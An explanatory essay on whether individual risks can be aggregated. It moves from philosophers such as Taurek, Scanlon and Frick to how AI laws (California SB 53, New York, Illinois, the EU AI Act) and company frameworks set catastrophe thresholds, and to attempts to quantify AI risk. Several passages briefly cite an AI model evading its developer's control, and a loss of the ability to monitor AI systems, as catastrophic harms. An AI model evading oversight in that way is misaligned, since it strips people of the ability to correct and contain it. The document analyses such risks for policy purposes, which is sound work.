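The philosopher John Taurek asked in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) what we should do with a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of survival. He argued that each of the five would lose only his own life, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as the one person's.

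If we give the drug to the five, one person dies, whereas if we toss a coin, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, or 3. Taurek doesn't dispute this arithmetic, but he doesn't think it shows that we ought to save the five. He comes closer to denying that a sum is meaningful when he discusses pain, since he doubts that many people's minor headaches add up to anything that weighs against one person's agony. Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that more people in pain can mean a greater total of pain, even though no single person feels that total.

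T. M. Scanlon reaches a less extreme conclusion in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an action is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, so they cannot combine their complaints.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. If Jones's pain were a million times as bad as one viewer's disappointment, simply adding up the harms would favor leaving him there once more than a million people were watching. Scanlon says the staff must free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint remotely as serious as his.

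Scanlon lets numbers count when the harms are equally serious. If we would toss a coin to decide which of two people to save, and a third person could then be saved along with one of them, the third person can complain if we still toss the coin, because their presence has made no difference. Michael Otsuka and others object that this complaint has force only when combined with someone else's, and Scanlon's theory was supposed to rule out combining complaints.

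### A million vaccinated children

Scanlon's theory has trouble with risk. Almost any useful activity, from driving to building television stations, will eventually kill somebody, and the victim's complaint is far more serious than anyone's interest in convenience. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that we should judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. A small chance of death then gives a person only a small complaint, which a large enough benefit to that person can outweigh.

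Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The versions of his example give three possible vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| B | Each has a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death | 1,000 |
| C | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name will die | 1,000 |

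Minimising deaths would mean choosing A. Frick thinks B is permissible, because it is reasonable to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid certain paralysis. We can offer this justification to every child's parents in B, but not to the parents of the 1,000 named children in C. Expected deaths are the same for B and C, so a regulator who looked only at the total would miss this difference.

Sophia Reibetanz had already objected to this approach in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argues that when we know a policy will harm somebody, that person's complaint should reflect the full harm, even if we can't yet say who it will be. With so many children, we can be practically certain that B will kill about 1,000 of them, so on her view those children's complaints should reflect the full harm of death.

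Frick replies by dividing the programme into single decisions. Giving B to each child is in that child's interest. If no single injection wrongs anybody, he sees no reason why a million of them should. A regulator who thinks in terms of totals may disagree, because the 1,000 deaths become visible only when someone adds up the decisions.

The objection is harder to answer if the victims' fate is already settled. Suppose vaccine B fails only in 1,000 children who carry a gene that no test can detect. Each child's risk is 1 in 1,000 as far as anybody can tell, so Frick's approach seems to allow the programme. If a test became available, doctors could name the 1,000 children and B would become C, although the same children would die in both cases. Officials who wanted to go ahead would have a reason not to develop the test.

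A supporter of Frick can answer that people must justify their decisions using the information they have. But the verdict then depends on individual risks that change with the assessor's information, while the expected total stays at 1,000 before and after the test. Someone who thinks individual risk is too subjective to sum can't easily use it to reject a judgment based on the total.

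## What AI laws and company frameworks measure

Laws on advanced AI now define a catastrophe partly by the number of people it would harm. If nobody can meaningfully add one person's risk to another's, these definitions might seem to rest on a mistake. Whether they do depends on what each law or company framework measures. Four questions help to find out:

- Does it count victims together?
- Does it set deaths beside money?
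- Does it state a numerical probability?
- Does it add up individual risks?

### Four kinds of threshold

A harm threshold is a stated amount of death, injury or damage above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given amount of harm that someone will accept, such as HSE's limit for large industrial accidents. A capability threshold is an ability of an AI model that triggers safeguards. A computing-power threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

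| Threshold | Example | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | How many people an incident would harm |
| Risk | An accident that kills 50 or more people, at most once in 5,000 years | How many people it would harm, and how often |
| Capability | A model can find software flaws that would take experts a month | How the model performs in tests |
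| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | How much computing the developer used |

Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A developer can work out how many operations a training run will use before it starts, but can only guess how many people an incident would harm.

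California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses several kinds of threshold. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models have heavier duties if their yearly revenue is above $500 million. A harm threshold determines which dangers they must assess, and they set their own capability thresholds to help with the assessment.

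### The texts and their wording

The wording of California's law below comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Both the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks.

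The European Union's AI Act is broader, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with it. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the outcomes the company wants to prevent and how it decides whether a model could contribute to them.

| Text | Models covered | Harm or risk described |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident |
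| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The same models, if the provider signs | "Systemic risks", judged against criteria that each provider specifies |
| Meta, version 2 | Meta's most advanced models | Cyberattacks or scams that cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI |

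In the three American laws, the harm must come from an incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

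In California, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. A developer does not automatically break the law if its model poses a catastrophic risk.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a similar ban in the original RAISE Act. To apply such a ban, someone would have to decide how much risk was too much. Current laws mostly require developers to disclose what they have decided for themselves, so a rougher definition of catastrophe may be enough for these laws than for a ban.

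### Does SB 53 value a person at $20 million?

If harm to 50 people is as bad as a loss of $1 billion, each person counts for $20 million. That figure is not absurd, since it is about 1.4 times the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. At the department's value, 50 deaths would count as $710 million.

But SB 53 contains no exchange rate between people and money. An airline may charge extra for bags heavier than 23 kg or longer than 80 cm without deciding how many centimetres equal a kilogram. SB 53 also joins its two limits with "or", and an incident that stays within both is not catastrophic, however close it comes to each. The difference shows up when an incident causes both kinds of harm:

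| Incident | Total at $20 million a person | Above a limit in SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 51 people seriously injured, no property damage | $1.02 billion | Yes |
| Nobody hurt, $1.1 billion in damage | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| 40 people killed, $900 million in damage | $1.7 billion | No |
| 50 people killed, $1 billion in damage | $2 billion | No |

If legislators had wanted to price each victim at $20 million, they would have included the last two incidents, which have the largest totals.

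The bill's history also suggests that legislators set the limits for people and money separately, rather than from an implicit price per person. In July 2025 the limits were 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million a person, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September legislators had cut the first limit to 50 people and left the second unchanged. If they had been working from a price per person, they would have had to double it in two months.

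A price per victim would also have to treat a serious injury as equal to a death. The limit of 50 doesn't distinguish between them, so 51 serious injuries exceed it and 50 deaths do not. This would be a strange way to rank the two incidents, but the law only needs a line that developers can use to decide which dangers to assess.

Legislators had to compare lives and money to some extent. They judged a $1 billion property loss serious enough to deserve the same disclosure duties as harm to more than 50 people. Someone can agree with that judgment without knowing which is worse, much as Sen's council could approve some proposals without an exact exchange rate.

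Each limit also adds up harms to different parties. The limit for people counts every victim equally, whatever their age or health. The limit for money adds losses to different owners, so 200,000 families who each lose $6,000 count for as much as a company that loses $1.2 billion. Like the value of a statistical life, this treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone.

Legislators also decided which harms to leave out. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so an incident that reduces stock market value by $10 billion could still be below the limit. They excluded harm from lawful federal government activity too, regardless of the death toll. These exclusions support Slovic's claim that a measure of risk reflects the values of whoever chooses it.

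### One incident at a time

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack 1,000 hospitals, one after another, without supervising it. Each attack delays treatment, kills 2 patients and causes $2 million in damage. The total is 2,000 deaths and $2 billion in damage, above both thresholds in SB 53. But if each attack is a separate incident, none of them comes near either threshold.

Now suppose another model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a single attack that would kill 1,000 people.

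| | Many hospital attacks | One possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in the year | 2,000 | 1 |
| Most deaths in one incident | 2 | 1,000 |
| Large enough for SB 53? | No | Yes |

A regulator trying to minimise expected deaths would worry far more about the hospital attacks. But SB 53 applies only to the other danger, and only if a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material". So the law's test adds up victims but doesn't measure expected harm.

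This definition of catastrophic risk resembles one point on an F-N curve, the chance of an event that harms more than 50 people. The rest of the curve doesn't affect whether a risk counts as catastrophic, so an incident that injures 51 people falls into the same category as one that kills 51 million.

For the same reason, nobody could apply the definition by adding up individual risks. The faulty appliances and the dam described earlier posed the same individual risks, but only the dam could harm more than 50 people in one incident.

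The act does not define what counts as one incident. The July version covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a prosecutor might have treated 1,000 attacks by one gang as a single course of conduct. The final version keeps only "a single incident", but a court could still decide that a coordinated campaign was one incident. Deaths that are far below the limit when each attack is counted separately would then be far above it.

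The law also covers some smaller harms. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include losing control of a frontier model in a way that kills or injures even one person. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with combined information about these incidents, so officials can add up some harms that are too small to be catastrophic. The hospital attacks might not appear in that report, because the criminals used the model as they intended and nobody lost control of it.

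There are reasonable grounds for a separate rule about large incidents. Ordinary criminal law already applies to a theft or a killing, while an attack that harms thousands may overwhelm the emergency services. But these grounds do not show that 1,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 2,000 deaths in many smaller ones.

### A risk without a number

SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" but sets no probability threshold for it. One developer might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly attack as material, while another might ignore anything below 1 in 100. They could also disagree about how likely the attack is, like the two engineers who inspected the dam.

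The developer writes the framework, carries out the first assessment and publishes a summary. The state can penalise a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Honest assessors can therefore reach very different conclusions.

A court might also have to decide whether a small chance becomes material when the possible harm is very large. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that injures 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one that injures 10 million. The expected number of injuries is 0.06 for the first model and 100 for the second, but an assessor who considers only probability will be more concerned about the first.

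The US Supreme Court took the second approach in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors. It held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. If courts read "material" in SB 53 in a similar way, whether a risk is material would depend on something close to its expected harm. But that case concerned investors' decisions, and a court might not extend it to public safety.

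The law also leaves open how to count harm that the model only partly causes. Suppose terrorists have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 500 people, and a model's advice raises this to 12%. The model adds 10 expected deaths, raising the total from 50 to 60. Under SB 53 the relevant death toll is 500, because the model need only "materially contribute" to the attack. The assessor must also judge whether two percentage points are a material contribution.

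New York and Illinois have the same gaps because they copied the definition. They differ mainly in how they check on developers. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. An auditor could tell whether a developer had followed its framework, but not which probability was correct.

### Europe's "systemic risk"

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on people and society. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, notes that the risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products. The definition doesn't specify a number of victims or an amount of money.

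This definition can include many small harms. If a model gave 100,000 people slightly worse medical advice and 200 of them died at different times, an assessor could treat the deaths as one effect on public health. Under SB 53, the deaths would probably be separate incidents, and bad advice is not among the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

This flexibility means the European definition gives less guidance on how large an effect must be to qualify. The phrase "society as a whole" doesn't specify an amount of harm, and harm to fundamental rights has no obvious unit. An assessor must still compare very different harms, but the Act provides no scale for comparing them.

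The Act's general definition of risk comes closer to expected harm, since it combines the probability of harm with its severity. But the Act does not require anyone to multiply the two. A provider could use a table with rows for "unlikely" and "likely" and columns for "moderate" and "severe" without calculating an expected number of deaths.

Under Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act, providers that sign the code set their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, then decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities before they assess it. This stops a company from raising its limit after a disappointing test.

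Setting the criteria in advance makes them harder to manipulate but no less subjective. Two providers with identical models could choose different limits, so one might release its model and the other might not. CSET acknowledges that tolerance for risk may vary among the people affected. The Code handles this disagreement by making each provider commit to its own limits.

### Company frameworks

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its staff and outside experts work out "threat scenarios", ways an AI model could help cause one of these outcomes, and then identify the abilities the model would need. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find.

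To be included, an outcome must meet four criteria:

- It is plausible, so Meta can describe a way for it to happen and simulate it.
- It is catastrophic, with large, devastating and possibly irreversible effects.
- It is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI.
- Its effects are either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta's requirement that an outcome be "net new" brings it closer to measuring the harm that AI adds. In the terrorist example, the focus would be on the change from 10% to 12% rather than the death toll of 500. But Meta uses the requirement to decide which outcomes to include, and does not calculate the difference.

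Meta's framework treats scams differently from the single-incident rule in SB 53. It lists large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud and extortion as one catastrophic outcome. In one scenario, AI targets victims across many platforms and moves the stolen money. If 200,000 people each lost $10,000, Meta could count the $2 billion as one outcome, even though each theft was small. The framework does not give a figure for "significant".

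For loss of control, Meta lists failures, such as being unable to monitor what an AI system is doing, instead of counting victims, because it considers many of the resulting harms too hard to foresee. It assumes that these failures would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. Someone could test for such a failure without knowing how many people it would kill, but would have no reason to call it catastrophic without Meta's assumption.

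Meta then gives the model one of three risk levels:

| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | No specific safeguards against catastrophic outcomes |
| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before release |
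| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Safeguards before development continues |

Meta describes the starting level as an "aggregation" of assessments across scenarios and outcomes. A model reaches the high level if it could substantially contribute to any one scenario, so the result depends on the worst scenario rather than on a sum.

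Suppose a company put numbers on these judgements and called a scenario serious if its yearly probability was above 1.5%. A model with one scenario at 2% would fail, but a model with ten independent scenarios at 1% each would pass, even though the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Evans and Verlander found a similar fault in limit lines for industrial accidents. Meta could avoid the problem by considering its scenarios together when it reviews the risk that remains after safeguards.

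None of the levels includes a probability. Two named officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level, so it is clear whose judgement counts. A model can also reach the critical level because it creates new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately describe or limit. Adams argued that scientists may know too little about some risks to quote odds, and this rule lets Meta act in that situation.

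Other companies have used measures closer to those in the American laws, but with much higher numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

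If 2,000 deaths were equivalent to $200 billion, each death would count for $100 million, five times the figure that a similar calculation gives for SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic probably chose two round numbers to describe something terrible, and didn't mean to value lives so highly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 came closest to the language of expected harm, describing several dangerous capability levels in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale". Read literally, this phrase requires estimates of probability-weighted harm with and without the model. But the levels included no figure for either, and by "expected" the company may have meant only that it anticipated serious harm.

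### Can capability and computing thresholds avoid the problem?

Someone who doubts that risks can be compared on a single scale might welcome a threshold based on what a model can do. Testers can determine in a laboratory whether a model can find a certain software flaw. They do not need to agree on how likely a criminal is to use the model, how many people would suffer, or whether a death is worse than a bankruptcy.

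Computing power is even easier to agree on. Under SB 53, the developer measures it by adding up the operations in the original training run and any later modifications. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check, both of which would be hard if the definition used a probability of catastrophe.

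Two assessors can agree that a model's training used 2 × 10²⁶ operations even if one thinks the model has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a disaster and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 1 million. The law can therefore apply without the assessors agreeing on the risk.

Someone still had to decide which capabilities matter. A developer could test how well a model writes sonnets, but no framework requires safeguards for that. SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so they have to start from the law's figures for deaths and damage. Meta also starts with outcomes and works back to capabilities.

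Somebody also has to decide how capable is too capable. Suppose a company can stop its models at either of two scores on a test of knowledge about biological weapons:

| Score that triggers safeguards | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Harmless models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 30 |
| 80 | 6 | 5 |

The lower score catches three more dangerous models but delays 25 more harmless ones. The company cannot tell from the test results whether that is worthwhile. It has to compare the harm the three models might do with the downsides of the delays, even if it never estimates either one numerically.

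Computing thresholds involve the same kind of choice. California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies, though they acknowledged that less advanced models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models and imposes more costs.

Capability thresholds can also ignore the number of people who use a model. Suppose 1 in 10 million users would try to build a weapon each year. On average, a model with 1,000 users would be involved in 0.0001 attempts a year, and an equally capable model with 1 billion users would be involved in 100. A capability test would give the same result for both. Adler's objection to rules based on individual risk alone applies here too.

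Some rules partly correct for this by considering how many people may be exposed to harm. Meta considers how it plans to release a model, since a small trial may be safer than publishing the model for anyone to copy. The EU can consider the number of users when deciding whether a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk.

Still, the reply does not show that every capability threshold depends on an unstated sum of expected harms. A company might refuse to help anyone make nerve gas, however few people the gas would kill, because it thinks helping is wrong. Other companies might set a threshold by asking whether a possible attack is clearly much worse than a delay. This requires a rough comparison of harms, but not a calculation of expected deaths.

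### What each text adds up

The four questions can now be put to the definitions and risk levels:

| Text | Counts victims together? | Sets deaths beside money? | States a probability? | Adds individual risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, within one incident | Yes, as separate limits | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Not by number, but harm must be able to spread at scale | No money figure | No | No |
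| Meta, version 2 | Yes, but without a figure | Yes, as alternatives | No | No |
| OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2023) | Yes, in the thousands | Yes, as alternatives | No | No |

The three American laws rely on a simple form of societal risk. Developers have to judge whether there is a material chance that one event will harm more than 50 people. They can do this without knowing anyone's individual risk, but they have to treat the victims as countable and decide where one incident ends and another begins.

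The EU texts leave providers more choice in how to measure harm. One provider could estimate expected deaths, while another could use broad categories of severity. Neither could decide which risks were acceptable without judging that some effects on society were larger than others.

Meta assumes it can recognise casualties or losses as "large-scale" without a common unit, then sets the risk level according to the most worrying scenario. The older OpenAI and Anthropic definitions gave clearer figures but, like the American laws, used deaths and money as alternative measures. Only Google DeepMind's wording suggested expected harm, and a company could have applied even that wording without adding one person's probability to another's.

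A critic who rejects sums of individual risks can therefore accept the arithmetic in these texts but still object to who makes the judgements. In most cases, the company that wants to release a model also decides how likely a disaster is and, outside the three American states, how large a disaster must be to count.

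## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be estimated well enough for a limit

Most AI laws and company frameworks specify how large a catastrophe would be, but not the probability at which a company has to stop. Some researchers want regulators to set a limit on that probability, as they do for aircraft and nuclear plants. A limit is useful only if assessors can tell whether a model exceeds it, and their estimates of the largest AI risks can differ by more than a factor of 100.

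### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made the first detailed proposal. It has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a stated amount.
2. Build risk models, which trace the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm.
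3. Use the risk models to find the abilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Those abilities become the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Two assessors, Lena and Omar, estimate how much risk a model adds at each score on a test of dangerous knowledge:

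| Test score | Lena's estimate of the added risk | Omar's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Lena would require safeguards above a score of 80, and Omar above 60. Once the regulator has chosen a threshold, they can both apply it without arguing about probabilities, but choosing the threshold requires that argument.

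Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A regulator can set the same risk limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a company instead chooses each capability threshold separately, it may accept more danger from one than from the other without noticing. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

The limit has to specify which risks it covers. American rocket launches once had three limits of 30 in 1 million, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in 1 million for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits.

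Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it is unclear what baseline the increase should be measured from. If a company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, it may conclude that its own model makes little difference, and its rivals may reason the same way.

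They also have serious reservations:

- There is little data from past incidents, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement.
- A general-purpose technology has countless effects, and a company cannot be responsible for all of them.
- Companies that want to release a model have a reason to produce low estimates.
- Someone has to decide how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI.

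For these reasons, they recommend using risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would give the limits more authority if estimates became more reliable.

Other researchers recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, because data are limited and AI is changing quickly. They would also set thresholds for discrimination and economic disruption, which are harder to express as a number of deaths.

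Progress since 2024 has been limited. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still list unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, including how to set criteria, judge likelihood and decide which risks to accept. They separate problems where scientists disagree from those where companies have not adopted agreed practices, because more research would help only with the first kind. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

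### When everyone shares the same risk

If an AI-caused event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it would equal the probability of the event, however careful they were. Adams's objection that an average conceals differences between drivers would not apply. Assessors would also not need to work out how the deaths were linked.

In the UK nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues report, a member of the public's risk of death from a plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million. If an event that would kill all 8.2 billion people had a probability of 1 in 1 million a year, then:

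expected deaths = 8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 a year

Few people would call that broadly acceptable, although each person's risk is one that regulators routinely allow. The individual limit was meant for a plant with a limited number of neighbours. Limits on large accidents take the number of deaths into account, but they give strange results when someone extends them to the whole population:

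| Rule | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, with frequency × deaths held constant | 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |
| Dutch formula, 0.001 ÷ N² | 1 in 67 billion trillion | Almost none |

HSE and the Dutch authorities did not design their limits for extinction, and no assessor could show that a real activity met either limit if it were extended to cover extinction. Regulators differ widely even on ordinary disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion.

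Assessors who agree on the probability of extinction can easily calculate the expected number of deaths, so any dispute about that number is a dispute about the probability.

### Modelling a cyberattack step by step

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate AI risks by dividing them into parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

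expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 criminal gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, would cause $50 million of damage a year on average. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). Disagreements multiply in the same way, so an expert whose estimate of every factor was twice a colleague's would get a total 16 times as high.

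To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. They ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiply these chances together. An attack with ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success will work 35% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 95%, the attack will work 60% of the time.

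The researchers first used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for attacks without AI. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Their answers link the risk to test scores, as the proposal from Koessler and colleagues requires.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and gave new ones.

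The experts' ranges can matter as much as their best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 20, but the true number could be as low as 10 or as high as 120, the average is 35. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' distributions, one expert at a time, and combines the results with equal weights. This is a form of linear pooling, so an expert with very high estimates can have a large effect on the average.

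The nine experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage.

The human and simulated experts disagreed considerably about the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human estimate. The human experts' actual estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

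This makes the results for the other eight scenarios doubtful. In two of them, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues suggest this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think comparisons between risks can be useful.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the project, suspects that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if researchers asked them directly how much damage a model would cause, instead of working through each step. The step-by-step approach at least shows where experts disagree. Two people who give totals of $50 million and $800 million may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers.

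A more important limitation for catastrophes is that the models estimate average yearly damage. Rare disasters may contribute much of that average, but experts find them hard to take into account. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a certain amount. A limit on societal risk requires that probability.

### Attacks that have never happened

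Experts on biological weapons have very few attacks to study, whereas cybersecurity experts have decades of incident reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that the biological weapons experts must rely more heavily on reasoning about attacks that have not occurred. It therefore recommends panels that include experts on weapons and defence as well as biology, and training the panel members in how to state probabilities.

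*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes work by Righetti that makes estimates of catastrophic AI risk conditional. For instance, Righetti asks how much the chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Researchers could test the students' abilities in a controlled study, but they would still have to guess how many people with those abilities would want to cause an epidemic.

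GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also converts test results into estimates of risk. It gives the author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles beside those of reviewers, so readers can see how uncertain each assessor is and how much they disagree.

Another approach adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Murray, Barrett and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of probability instead of exact figures, with this formula:

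chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance of misuse if it exists × chance of harm if someone misuses it

Broad probability bands avoid false precision, but multiplying them produces an even broader band. Suppose an assessor puts the first of three chances between 10% and 100%, and the other two between 1% and 10%. The chance of harm, which is their product, could then be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The assessor could rule out a 50% chance of harm, but could not tell whether the risk was below a limit of 1 in 1,000.

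Some assessors decline to give a figure for the least understood dangers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars between smaller states might affect AI risks. It breaks the risks of terrorism and of escalation to a war between great powers into factors, but gives no figures for loss of control over AI because such figures would be falsely precise. Even for terrorism and escalation, its estimates give only the level of confidence that a factor will rise or fall, not the size of the change.

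### What experts predict

Researchers can also ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. They considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them an average chance of more than 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. The average chances for four of the risks were:

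| Risk | Current practices | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The four averages in the first column add up to 77%, but that is not the chance of a catastrophe, because a single attack with an AI-designed weapon could fall under several headings. If the averages were one assessor's probabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 77%, depending on how much the categories overlapped. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined chance.

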